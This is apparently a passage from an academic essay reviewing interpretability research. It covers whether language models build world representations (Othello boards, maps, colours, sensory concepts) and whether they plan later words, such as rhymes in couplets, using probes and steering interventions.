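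Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves such as "C5". Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Nothing in the training data described the board, the colours or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction in new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games doesn't explain this result, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they left out of the training data every game that began with C5, a quarter of all possible games.

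Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. The best ones were wrong on 1.7% of squares, while similar probes on an untrained model were wrong on about 26%. Next they picked a square with, say, a white disc, adjusted the hidden states until the probe read black, and let the model predict the next move. If the model used this information, its predictions should match the legal moves on the board with the black disc. They nearly did, with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had stayed the same. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, which the model can't have learned about from any transcript.

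They were wrong to conclude that the model represented the board in a complicated way. They thought so because only their nonlinear probes had succeeded. A linear probe, which only adds up the numbers in the hidden state with different weights, was wrong on more than 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probe had failed because the discs were labelled by colour. The model represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Whether a disc is black therefore depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't combine two facts in that way. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was right 99.6% of the time. Nanda and colleagues could then change a disc's owner just by adding a vector in each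 layer. The hidden states tracked the board in different categories from the ones researchers first looked for, which is a mild case of what Coelho Mollo and Millière call alien content.

From about halfway through a game, the model often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than it works out the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough by then, since any given empty square is more likely to be a legal move as the game goes on. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions late in the game, so the model seems to use both the board and simpler rules. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) therefore treats the board representation as only a partial explanation of the model's behaviour.

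Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the result to other models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that all of them learned the layout of the board and represented it in very similar ways.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote that the Othello work supports the conclusion that language models build world models, and he linked this to understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) objects that the experiments support only the narrower conclusion that the model represents the board in a way that helps it predict moves. This seems right, because every Othello transcript obeys the same exact rules, whereas text about rivers includes novels and mistakes. But the experiments do refute the claim that a system trained to predict sequences can learn only surface patterns. They also support Coelho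 Mollo and Millière's tentative argument that pretraining can select for states that track what a text is about, which the two found most convincing for records of board games.

### Colours, directions and maps

Abdou and colleagues (2021) looked for similar structure in BERT, a language model trained on ordinary text. They compared its hidden states for colour words with a standard three-dimensional colour space, in which similar colours are close together. Li and colleagues report that the two arrangements were geometrically related.

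Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a model could learn to map words for directions and colours onto a simple grid and numeric colour codes after a few examples. For instance, they showed models what "left" meant in a small grid drawn with text characters, then tested them on "right". They ran the same kind of test with colour words and the number codes that screens use for colours. Smaller models did poorly, but the largest, GPT-3, got several concepts right that the examples hadn't covered. It could only do this if the relations among the words in the model already resembled the relations among the directions or colours.

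Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) gave the Llama-2 models the names of places and trained linear probes to predict each place's coordinates from the hidden states. The predictions were accurate enough to produce a recognisable map of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark also used probes to predict dates from the hidden states for the names of historical figures and works of art.

A place's name can give away its location, however. You don't need a map to guess that a town ending in "-ville" is more likely to be in France or the United States than in Japan. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far such clues go by predicting coordinates from the groups of two to four letters in each name, without a language model. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average location. For places around the world, spelling alone scored 0.61. The question is then how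 much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

share of the gap closed = (probe's score − score from the input alone) ÷ (1 − score from the input alone)

A probe that scored 0.91 would close (0.91 − 0.61) ÷ 0.39, or about 77%, of the gap. The published probes closed between 63% and 77% for places around the world and in the United States, so spelling doesn't explain those maps. The map of New York City did much worse, as did some other well-known results.

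| What the probe reads | Predicted from the input alone | Read from hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Locations in New York City (R²) | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| Othello discs as black, white or empty, with a linear probe (accuracy) | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello discs as mine, yours or empty, with a linear probe (accuracy) | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| A user's age, gender, education and social status (accuracy) | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
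| Whether a Spanish–English translation is correct, after training on number comparisons (accuracy) | 0.49 | 0.97 |

For Othello, the baseline prediction from the input used only who had placed each disc and ignored later changes of colour. The score for "mine" and "yours" is evidence that the model follows the game, but the score of the linear black-or-white probe is not, because that probe did worse than the baseline.

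The last row comes from work by Marks and Tegmark on whether models represent truth. A probe trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger could also tell correct translations from incorrect ones. Letter and word patterns didn't carry over between the two subjects, so the model's representations of true statements about them seem to share something. But the result depends on the training examples. According to Millière and Buckner, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes for truth could do worse than chance on negations of their training statements. In Garg's comparison, probes trained on statements about cities together with their negations scored at least 0.96 on negated translations.

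These comparisons show that the hidden states contain information beyond what the input provides, but they don't test whether the model uses that information. The evidence for maps is therefore weaker than the evidence for the Othello board. It supports the view of Piantadosi and Hill, who expect models to learn how places and colours are related, more than that of Coelho Mollo and Millière, who also require the model to use what it has learned.

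### Good directions from an incoherent map

A model can give accurate directions without a coherent map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on routes through Manhattan. Each route listed a starting point and a destination, followed by directions such as "north" and "east". In one version, the starting points and destinations came from real taxi rides. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time, and probes could usually read the current intersection from its hidden states.

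Vafa and colleagues argue that such tests are too easy, and give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. To detect that the program ignores the board, a test has to look more than one move ahead.

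They therefore compared pairs of routes that reached the same intersection and had the same destination. The streets ahead are identical, so a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after either route. They also forced the models to take random turns, as a driver might have to because of roadworks.

| Model trained on | Probe reads the current intersection | Allows the same continuations from the same place | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn |
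|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 91% | 10% | 99% | 69% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% | 99% |

Vafa and colleagues drew the map that best fitted the routes from the random-walk model. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Random transcription mistakes couldn't explain this, because adding the same number of mistakes to correct routes produced a map much closer to the real one.

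The probe results are compatible with the bad map, because a model's internal state can track position on familiar kinds of route even if the model hasn't learned how all the streets connect. Someone who attributes a map of Manhattan to the shortest-route model will predict its normal routes well but its response to detours badly. An interpretationist therefore has a reason to attribute something less than a map.

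The training data made a large difference. The Othello model trained on random games also passed these tests, while the one trained on championship games mostly failed and broke down as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves. Random play includes strange positions that experts avoid. Ordinary text may be more like championship games, since people seldom write down what would happen in unexpected situations. Vafa and colleagues found a similar weakness in large language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about how three people were seated, but when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible.

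### How flowers smell

Maps and boards are fairly easy to describe in words, but it is less obvious that text could teach a model how a flower smells or which muscles you use to pick it. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's ratings from two large existing databases. Some ratings measured qualities such as whether a word is pleasant or easy to imagine. Others measured how much people experience the thing through each of six senses, or through actions with five parts of the body. The models received almost the same instructions as the people had.

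Xu and colleagues then asked whether a model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of features for which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| | General features (7) | Senses (6) | Movement (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A second analysis compared how each model arranged whole groups of words, such as whether "pasta" was closer to "noodles" than to "roses". Agreement was again highest for the general features. For the OpenAI models it was lowest for movement, while for Google's models it was about as low for movement as for the senses.

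GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text. GPT-4 improved most over the text-only GPT-3.5 on features closely connected with vision, and how closely a feature was connected with vision explained about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini compared with PaLM, the figure was 26%. This suggests that images help, but the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways.

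The ratings are only indirect evidence about meaning. A model might know that people associate roses with smell without having anything like a memory of the smell, so a high score wouldn't show sensorimotor grounding. A low score doesn't show that its word "rose" fails to refer to roses either, because people who have never been able to smell can talk about roses. The results mainly count against the idea that text alone can teach a complete human concept, which Piantadosi and Hill don't claim. They can cite the general features as the part that text teaches well, while Harnad can cite movement, since he thinks learners ground words by acting on things.

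These four models are now old. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When the models rated nouns on 14 qualities such as colour, emotion and morality, the best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, out of a realistic maximum of about 0.87. Larger models did better. The models also listed whatever came to mind for abstract words like "justice". People often mention feelings and situations, but the models listed more associated words and fewer feelings. No model's pattern of answers correlated with people's above 0.38, although two groups of people would agree almost perfectly. Larger models did no better on this task.

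Chlapanis and colleagues also searched two of Google's Gemma 3 models for features, which are directions in the hidden states that researchers associate with one concept. Some matched people's ratings of the senses, emotion and social life. Strengthening the social feature raised the share of social answers by 14.7 percentage points, and strengthening the sensory feature raised the share of sensory answers by 5.3 points. So the models contain information about how people experience abstract concepts, and this information can affect what they write, but they use it less than people do. The training that turns models into chatbots may be part of the reason, since models without it were somewhat closer to people.

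### Connecting words with scenes and pictures

In 2025 Wu, Ma and colleagues studied how models learn to connect words with scenes during training. They trained small models on conversations with young children and descriptions of what was happening around them. A word such as "horse" had one token when it was part of the scene and a different one when somebody said it, so the models had to learn that the two went together. They did, and the researchers traced the connection to attention heads in the middle layers that pass information from the scene to the position where the model predicts the spoken word. The scene was also made of tokens, so critics such as Searle would say that the models had only connected symbols with other symbols. But the experiment shows how a model could use a link to a scene if a camera supplied one, and the researchers found a similar mechanism in models that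 process images.

Text models and image models may also become alike without any such link. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) suggested that the two are converging on the same representation of reality, because the same world produces both text and images. They checked whether pictures that an image model represented similarly had captions that a language model also represented similarly. The match was better for more capable language models.

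The match was still weak, with a highest score of about 0.16 on a scale where 1 would mean that the two models always picked the same neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether this counted as strong agreement. They also pointed out that pictures and text don't contain the same information. A belief in free speech, for example, is hard to photograph. Captions also favour a match, because a person has looked at each picture and written down what it shows. In a study by Pezzelle and colleagues that Chlapanis and colleagues discuss, training on pictures brought models closer to people's judgements about concrete words but made little difference for abstract ones.

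If the models do converge, this supports the view that text contains a great deal of the world's structure, but it doesn't show that the language model's states are about the things in the pictures.

### Four colours and a swap

The main objection to that conclusion is that the same structure can fit many different things. Suppose a model has learned only how similar four colours are to each other. The colours form a circle, with red opposite green and yellow opposite blue. Neighbours are 1 apart and opposites are 2 apart.

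| | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Yellow** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Green** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Blue** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose we swap two labels, so that the state we called "red" stands for green and the state we called "green" stands for red. Red and green are each at a distance of 1 from yellow and blue, and at a distance of 2 from each other, so the swap leaves every number in the table the same. We therefore can't tell from the table which state is about red. Of the 24 ways to match the four states with the four colours, eight fit the distances perfectly, and each state stands for red in two of those eight.

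The Othello model is a real example. Turning the board by 180 degrees moves C5 to F4 but leaves the rules and starting position unchanged. The same is true of two reflections, which move C5 to E3 and D6. Relabelling every square in any of these ways wouldn't change the statistics of random games. The model therefore can't learn from the moves which of the four squares "C5" is. Researchers can identify it with the probe, but only because they trained the probe with the correct labels.

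A theorist who identifies meaning with relations can answer that this ambiguity sometimes doesn't matter. Mathematicians can swap the number i with −i throughout arithmetic without making any true equation false, and nobody therefore thinks that "i" is meaningless. But people can see the difference between red and green, so a theory on which "red" could equally well mean green is incomplete.

### What could settle which colour is red

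Real structures are much less symmetrical than the circle of four colours. If the six distances between the colours were all different, only one of the 24 matchings would fit. Text also relates colours to other things. Blood is red and grass is green, so anyone who swapped red with green would also have to swap blood with grass, which would conflict with the fact that cows eat grass. With enough relations of this kind, there may be only one way to match a model's states with the things that people write about.

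This settles which colour is which only if we already know that the states are about colours. The same states would fit four towns spaced exactly like the four colours. The mathematician Max Newman argued more generally, against Bertrand Russell in 1928, that if you may choose any relations you like, you can find the same structure in any collection with enough members. A defender of structure therefore has to say why only some relations count, perhaps because those relations caused the patterns in the text. That is a sensible answer, but it no longer relies on structure alone.

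Another way to break the tie is to use outside information to fix a few points. In the circle, suppose a camera links one state with red things. Green must then be the opposite state, but yellow and blue could still be swapped. Linking a second state with yellow settles all four, though linking it with green would not help. Harnad's idea that a learner could ground about 1,000 words directly and get the rest from definitions works similarly.

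Patel and Pavlick's experiment suggests that a large model needs only a few examples to attach its structure to colours and directions. But the prompt supplied those examples, so the experiment doesn't show that the structure was already attached. The colour codes are also only numbers until a screen turns them into light. A robot with a camera wouldn't have this problem, and neither would a model trained on photographs, if we accept its images as a link to the things they show.

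Causal history could fix which colours the points stand for, without a camera. People mostly wrote "red" about red things, and their text shaped the model's weights. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's English\* example, people write the same strings as we do but mean different things by them. If "red" meant green in English\*, then on an externalist view a model trained on it would use "red" to refer to green, even though its weights were the same as our model's. Selection history would also determine what the hidden states represent in this way, if training had selected them for carrying information about colours.

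Millière and Buckner similarly hold that matching structures are so common that a match alone can't determine what a state is about. The system's success must also depend on the match. The Othello edits are good evidence of such dependence, while the colour and map probes are much weaker evidence. But a model trained on English\* would depend on its structure in exactly the same way as a model trained on English, so this dependence can't determine which colour "red" refers to.

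## Do models choose later words in advance and write towards them?

Researchers use probes and interventions, the same two methods as on the Othello board, to test whether a model's hidden states represent words it has yet to write. The two methods often give conflicting results on planning.

### Reading a reply before the model writes it

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded the hidden states of eight models at the end of a prompt, before the models began to reply. The researchers then tested whether probes could use those hidden states alone to predict the length of the reply, the number of steps in a maths solution, the animal in a story, the option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning, whether an answer would be correct, and whether the model would judge a statement accurately.

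The probes did better than chance on all six. Probes trained on one collection of stories or maths problems also worked on another. Within each model family, predictions were better for larger models. Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their replies, or to name the animal, in advance. The models did much worse than the probes, so their hidden states contained information missing from their estimates. Dong and colleagues conclude that a model plans at least part of its reply while it processes the prompt.

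In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a whole paragraph from a model's hidden states at the line break before it. They put those states into a second copy of the model, gave it no other text, and scored how similar its output was to the real paragraph. With a Llama model of three billion weights, the copy scored 0.43, slightly less than the 0.50 it scored when given the first five tokens of the paragraph instead. It scored 0.20 when given nothing. The original model, writing the paragraph again with all the earlier text, scored 0.82. When the researchers tried to read an outline of an entire reply from the hidden states at its start, they often got the general subject right but few of the details.

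A successful probe may have learned to work something out from a hidden state that the model itself never works out. To avoid this, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compressed groups of hidden states into a small set of codes and measured how much one code reveals about another. This quantity is their mutual information:

I(A; B) = the sum, over all pairs of codes a and b, of p(a, b) × log₂[p(a, b) ÷ (p(a) × p(b))]

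Here p(a, b) is how often codes a and b occur together. If A and B each have two equally common codes that always match, the mutual information is 2 × 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.25), or one bit. If the codes are unrelated, the mutual information is zero.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small models and measured how much information the codes for the prompt shared with the codes for each later token. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value after ten tokens. In a path-finding task, the model received a list of connections between numbered points, such as "11 8" and "2 8", and had to write a route from point 1 to point 2, such as "1 11 8 2". On short routes, however, its hidden states at the prompt shared more information with the stop just before the destination than with the first stop. A person might also solve such a puzzle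 by working back from the destination.

Each puzzle had two correct routes. When a model had found one, its hidden states at the prompt shared 7.6 times as much information with the other as with an incorrect route. For longer routes, the ratio was 1.45. How far ahead the hidden states carry information seems to depend on what the task requires.

### Counting in twos

A model's hidden state can contain information about later text without the model having planned that text. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. From the model's hidden state at 2, a probe could predict perfectly that it will soon write 10. But the model only has to add two each time, and nothing about 10 affects its choice of 4. Mutual information between early and late hidden states has the same weakness as evidence of planning.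 If the model counted in twos from a different number each time, those states would share a great deal of information, even though the model was still only adding two.

The animals in the stories could be a similar case. A story that opens beside a pond is likely to include a frog, so a probe that detects the pond will often predict the frog. Garg found the same kind of effect with maps, where the spelling of a place's name already indicates much about its location.

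Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and then tested whether the models used the information the probes had detected. They took two prompts that led to different animals and replaced all the hidden states at the last token of one prompt with those from the other. If these states determined the animal, the model should then have written about the other prompt's animal. Each model did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and most of the time the animal didn't change.

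The choice might still be spread over several positions, in which case changing one wouldn't be enough. But the stories showed little sign of preparation either. In one, a "small, curious fox" runs into a garage, and the words before "fox" would suit a kitten just as well.

A test of planning therefore has to change something inside the model. Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans a word only if it has an internal representation of the word that passes both of these tests:

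1. **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce the word later than the very next token.
2. **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make the planned word fit.

A model may choose a later word in advance without writing towards it. When a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin", its hidden state at "Texas" may already represent Austin. If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", this counts as choosing the word in advance. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so it probably isn't writing towards "Austin".

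Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine (2024) distinguished two explanations for why a model would represent a later word, which they called pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something now that is useful only later. For example, it might work out "Austin" at "Texas", even though predicting the next word, "is", doesn't depend on it. With breadcrumbs, the model computes what it needs for the next token, and the result happens to be useful later as well. To distinguish the two, they used myopic training, which gives the calculations at one position no credit for helping later positions.

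Changing a hidden state doesn't show whether the model computed it for a later word or for the next one, because the later word could depend on it either way. Backward planning also blurs this distinction, because representing a later word may help the model choose the next one. A model could then learn to write towards a word even if training rewarded each position only for its own next token.

### The carrot and the rabbit

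The best-known evidence that a model does both kinds of planning comes from a team at Anthropic, which develops Claude. In 2025 they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The team built an approximation of the model out of features and traced which of them had contributed to "rabbit". They found important features at the newline, the token that separates the two lines. There, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The team had expected the model to improvise, choosing "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the second line. Some features would promote words that rhyme with "grab it", others would promote words that made sense there, and the model would choose "rabbit" because it was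 promoted by both.

When the team then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed, from "like a starving" to "a powerful", to suit the new ending. The team traced part of this effect to the "rabbit" features promoting features for comparisons, which made the word "like" more probable. They also tested steering at different token positions, and it changed the last word only when applied at the newline.

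They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the next line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". With "green", the next line was "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it was about the path of a lone white rabbit. Other lines led up to the injected word less naturally. In a poem about a bot named Claude, the bot loved to chat "like a rabbit".

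This is hard to reconcile with the sceptic's explanation of rhymes. The program that looked up ten couplets used only the text, so nobody could have changed its ending without changing the text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team changed the ending and the words leading up to it while the first line stayed the same, so the model evidently can keep a plan somewhere outside the text.

The experiment gives less evidence about how often this happens. The team found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their method may have missed planned words in the rest, or the model may not always plan. Injecting "green" shows what the model does with a planned word once it has one, but the model wouldn't have picked "green" itself in an ordinary poem about moonlight.

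### Changing the rhyme in 23 models

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment. In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues designed a simpler version for models with public weights. They tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion weights.

To change a rhyme, they first collected 85 opening lines for each of ten rhymes. They recorded the hidden states at the end of every line and calculated a steering vector:

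steering vector = 1.5 × (average hidden state for lines with the new rhyme − average hidden state for lines with the old rhyme)

They added this vector at one token in one layer and let the model write the second line. One of their opening lines ends in "a bird's wing". Without steering, Gemma2 9B, which has 9 billion weights, followed it with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

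Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without steering. Steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of a couplet and the last word of the model's second line, then had the model complete the second line again. For example, if the first line ended in "brick" and the model had followed it with "And stood for years, enduring every trick", the model was given only "And stood for years, enduring every". If it still chose a word that rhymes with "brick" more often than chance, the rest of the second line must have led towards that rhyme. This happened in all 23 models. Lines that the models had written under steering also tended to lead towards the new rhyme.

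But a model might learn that certain phrases tend to lead to words that rhyme with "night" without having chosen between "light" and "night". When Maar and colleagues tried to steer two Gemma models from one of these words to the other, the effect was weaker. They could change a word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. They suspect that planning a specific word may require a larger model.

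They also traced how Gemma2 9B uses the rhyme. Throughout the second line, two attention heads take in information from the end of the first, but they usually make a difference only towards the end of the second line. In four couplets, replacing the output of these heads reproduced between 59% and 93% of the effect of steering. In the couplet about the brick house, the preferred ending changed from "every trick" to "sun and rain" after the model had written "And stood for years, enduring". If that is typical, the model prepares for the rhyme over a few words rather than the whole line.

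### An accountant, and one dog

Poems are unusual texts, but everyday English sometimes requires preparing for a later word too. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" if the noun that follows is "accountant" and with "a" if it is "bookkeeper". Hanna and Ameisen used sentences like this to test Qwen-3 models.

The smallest models always wrote "a". The 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. At the word "is", it had features for "accountant", which activated features for saying "an". When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for the planned word, "an" became less likely. When a model had wrongly preferred "a", making these features five times as strong raised the probability of "an". The same changes to random features didn't have these effects. Neither intervention had much effect when "a" was correct, probably because "a"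 is so common that predicting it doesn't depend on the planned noun.

Choosing "an accountant" may take no planning, since the phrase could be seen as almost a single unit. Hanna and Ameisen address this objection with sentences in which the verb depends on a number the model hasn't written yet. If there were five dogs and four went away, the model should continue "now there is 1". The larger models did this, while smaller ones produced sentences like "there are 1 dog". The smaller models could work out the number but didn't use it to choose the verb.

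Maar and colleagues found similar effects in question answering. Steering the answer from "an eye" towards "a heart" shifted the article from "an" towards "a" in all 23 models. They also asked Gemma3 27B how many keys were left if there had been seven and four were lost. After steering at the question mark, it wrote "is" in 93% of its answers and "1" in 58%. The verb alone did not lead to the number, because the model never wrote "1" when they put "is" into the prompt without steering. So the steering must have changed something about the number as well.

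These are clear cases of backward planning, but the planned word is only a token or two away. To test longer distances, Hanna and Ameisen used rhyming couplets. They had a Qwen model write 985 opening lines on subjects from first love to the weather, then had models of different sizes write the second lines. The 14B model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time.

When they traced how it did this, they found little planning for most of the second line. Near its end, features that mark the approaching end of a line became active. These directed attention back to the end of the first line and brought its rhyme forward. For example, after "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The sound of "stayed" reached the second line only about halfway through.

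Hanna and Ameisen then steered the models towards a new rhyme by weakening the features for the old rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthening those for the new one. In the larger models, the second line switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and its earlier words changed too. To test whether those words had changed to suit the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from the original second line and from the steered one, then had the model complete both while still steering towards the new rhyme. If the earlier words had been chosen to suit it, the steered line should have been easier to complete with that rhyme, but the model did about equally well with both. This suggests that the Qwen models choose a rhyme in advance but do little to choose earlier words that lead up to it.

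In a few couplets, however, the 14B model had a feature for a particular word, such as "night", before the word appeared, often in phrases like "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such features while models were continuing children's stories. In one story a girl saw a cat, and after the change she saw a cat "in the night". But at most about 10% of the continuations contained the word, made sense, and had changed the words before it to fit.

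### Memory of a rhyme or a plan for one

Steering at the last word of the first line can change the rhyme even if the model doesn't choose it in advance, so the change doesn't show that the model planned. The hidden state at "fright" represents the word "fright". If a researcher makes it more like the hidden state at "fear", the model may continue as if the first line had ended in "fear", and it could still choose the new rhyme at the last moment. Similarly, if you asked a friend to bring a wine that goes with fish, and could then change her memory so that she thought you had said beef, she would bring a different bottle even if she didn't choose it until she was in the shop.

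The newline is a better place to look because it is the same token whatever the rhyme, so any information about the rhyme there must have come from an earlier position. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two places in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion weights.

They began with probes. In ordinary text, a probe could predict the token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on how common each token is. In couplets, where the rhyming word came eight tokens after the newline on average, probes at the newline did far better. The newline probes also did better than probes at the first words of the second line, generally by a wider margin in larger models. Taken alone, these results would suggest that the largest models in all three families plan their rhymes at the newline.

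Then Ma and Rui patched the hidden states. They ran a model on a line that ended in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear". They copied a hidden state from the second run into the first and checked whether the couplet now rhymed with "fear". In one case the patched model ended the second line with "someone would appear". Patching at the last word worked in most models, but patching at the newline worked in only one, Gemma-3-27B.

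In the early layers of Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme depended on the hidden state at the last word. Around layer 30, that effect dropped sharply and the effect of the newline rose. At its peak, patching the newline produced the new rhyme in 63% of samples (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because there were only five pairs of prompts, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads. When they changed only what these heads carried from the last word to the newline, they got the new rhyme 57% of the time. Doing the same with five randomly chosen heads had no effect.

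In the other models, probes could often detect the rhyme at the newline, but changing it there made almost no difference. Those models kept using the last word of the first line throughout. As with the 10 in the counting example, a probe could find the information at the newline, but the model didn't depend on it.

Even in Gemma-3-27B, the newline might store only the sound to match. Ma and Rui didn't test whether the rhyme shaped the words before it. They supplied the first few words of the second line themselves and scored only how it ended. The Anthropic experiment gives stronger evidence on both points because its features stood for "rabbit" and "habit", and changing them changed the rest of the line.

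### Why the results differ

| Study | Models | Does changing an earlier state change the later word? | Do the words before it adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic team, couplets | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, at the newline; injected words ended 70% of lines | Yes, in the examples they analysed |
| Maar and colleagues, couplets | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Yes at the last word in all; clearly at the newline only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B | Yes, more than chance in all |
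| Maar and colleagues, answers | The same 23 models | Yes, though often only in part | Yes, "a" or "an" shifts to suit the answer |
| Hanna and Ameisen, articles and verbs | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Yes, strengthening its features often produces the word | Yes, most reliably in the 14B model |
| Hanna and Ameisen, couplets | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Yes, about 40% of the time in the larger models | Hardly at all |
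| Ma and Rui, couplets | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Yes at the last word in most; at the newline only in Gemma-3-27B (63%) | Not tested |

The studies disagree most in the last column. Maar and colleagues found backward planning in couplets from every model, including Qwen models, while Hanna and Ameisen found almost none. This is partly because they asked different questions. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and asked whether the second line still led towards its rhyme more often than chance, so even a slight tendency would count. Hanna and Ameisen asked whether a line written under steering prepared for the new rhyme better than the original line did. They also kept steering while the model filled in the last word, which pushed it towards the new rhyme whichever line it was completing and could have hidden a small difference between the two lines.

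Without that push, the model completed the steered lines with the old rhyme nearly 60% of the time, compared with almost 100% for its original lines. The steered lines might have suited the old rhyme less well. But Hanna and Ameisen had included only couplets the model had already rhymed correctly, so the score for the original lines was bound to be high. Running both tests on the same couplets would show how much of the disagreement comes from the tests.

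The results also depend on which models are tested. Qwen models aren't very good at rhyming. In Maar and colleagues' tests, the chat version of Gemma3 1B rhymed slightly better than the chat version of Qwen3 8B, which is eight times its size. Models that rhymed better also tended to score higher on their measures of planning, so Qwen models may be a poor choice for studying planned rhymes. Size alone can't explain which models use the newline, because Gemma2 9B does and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. Ma and Rui found only one model that uses the newline, but they didn't test Gemma2, so their finding doesn't conflict with Maar and colleagues' results.

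All these studies support forward planning in a weak sense, since something at the end of the first line affects the rhyme at the end of the second. If we set aside interventions at the last word, which may only change the model's memory, the evidence for a rhyme plan comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The evidence for backward planning over a word or two is much broader.

### How far ahead

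In these studies, interventions have shown planning over at most one line of verse, or about eight tokens. This refutes the view that a model never represents a word before reaching it, but it falls far short of the global plan that Wolfram said ChatGPT lacked. The studies do not show that a model's hidden states when it writes about the gardener's muddy boots already determine who committed the crime.

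For whole paragraphs, the evidence comes mainly from decoding a model's hidden states. Pochinkov and colleagues showed that the hidden states at a line break contain some information about the next paragraph, since a copy of the model could partly reconstruct the paragraph from them. But in normal use the model can also draw on the prompt and everything it has written, so it may not depend on that information. In Gemma-2-9B, the copy's text had an average similarity of 0.48 to the next paragraph when they used the line break, but only 0.12 when they used a token before it. They took this as moderate evidence that the model mostly concentrates on the paragraph it is writing.

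These models are much weaker than the best current ones, and planning generally increased with size within a model family, so the results are a poor guide to the limits of current models.

Pretraining may put little pressure on a model to plan far ahead, because the model predicts each token from the real text before it, a practice called teacher forcing. Suppose the text is "She is an accountant" and the model gives too much probability to "a". Its next prediction still starts from the real "an", so the mistake doesn't carry over to later tokens. A chatbot that writes "a", however, has to continue from "a". In on-policy training, which includes much of the reinforcement learning that developers use, the model learns from text it has written, so a badly chosen early word can spoil the rest of an answer and lower its reward. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that such training may put more pressure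 on models to plan, but they didn't test this.

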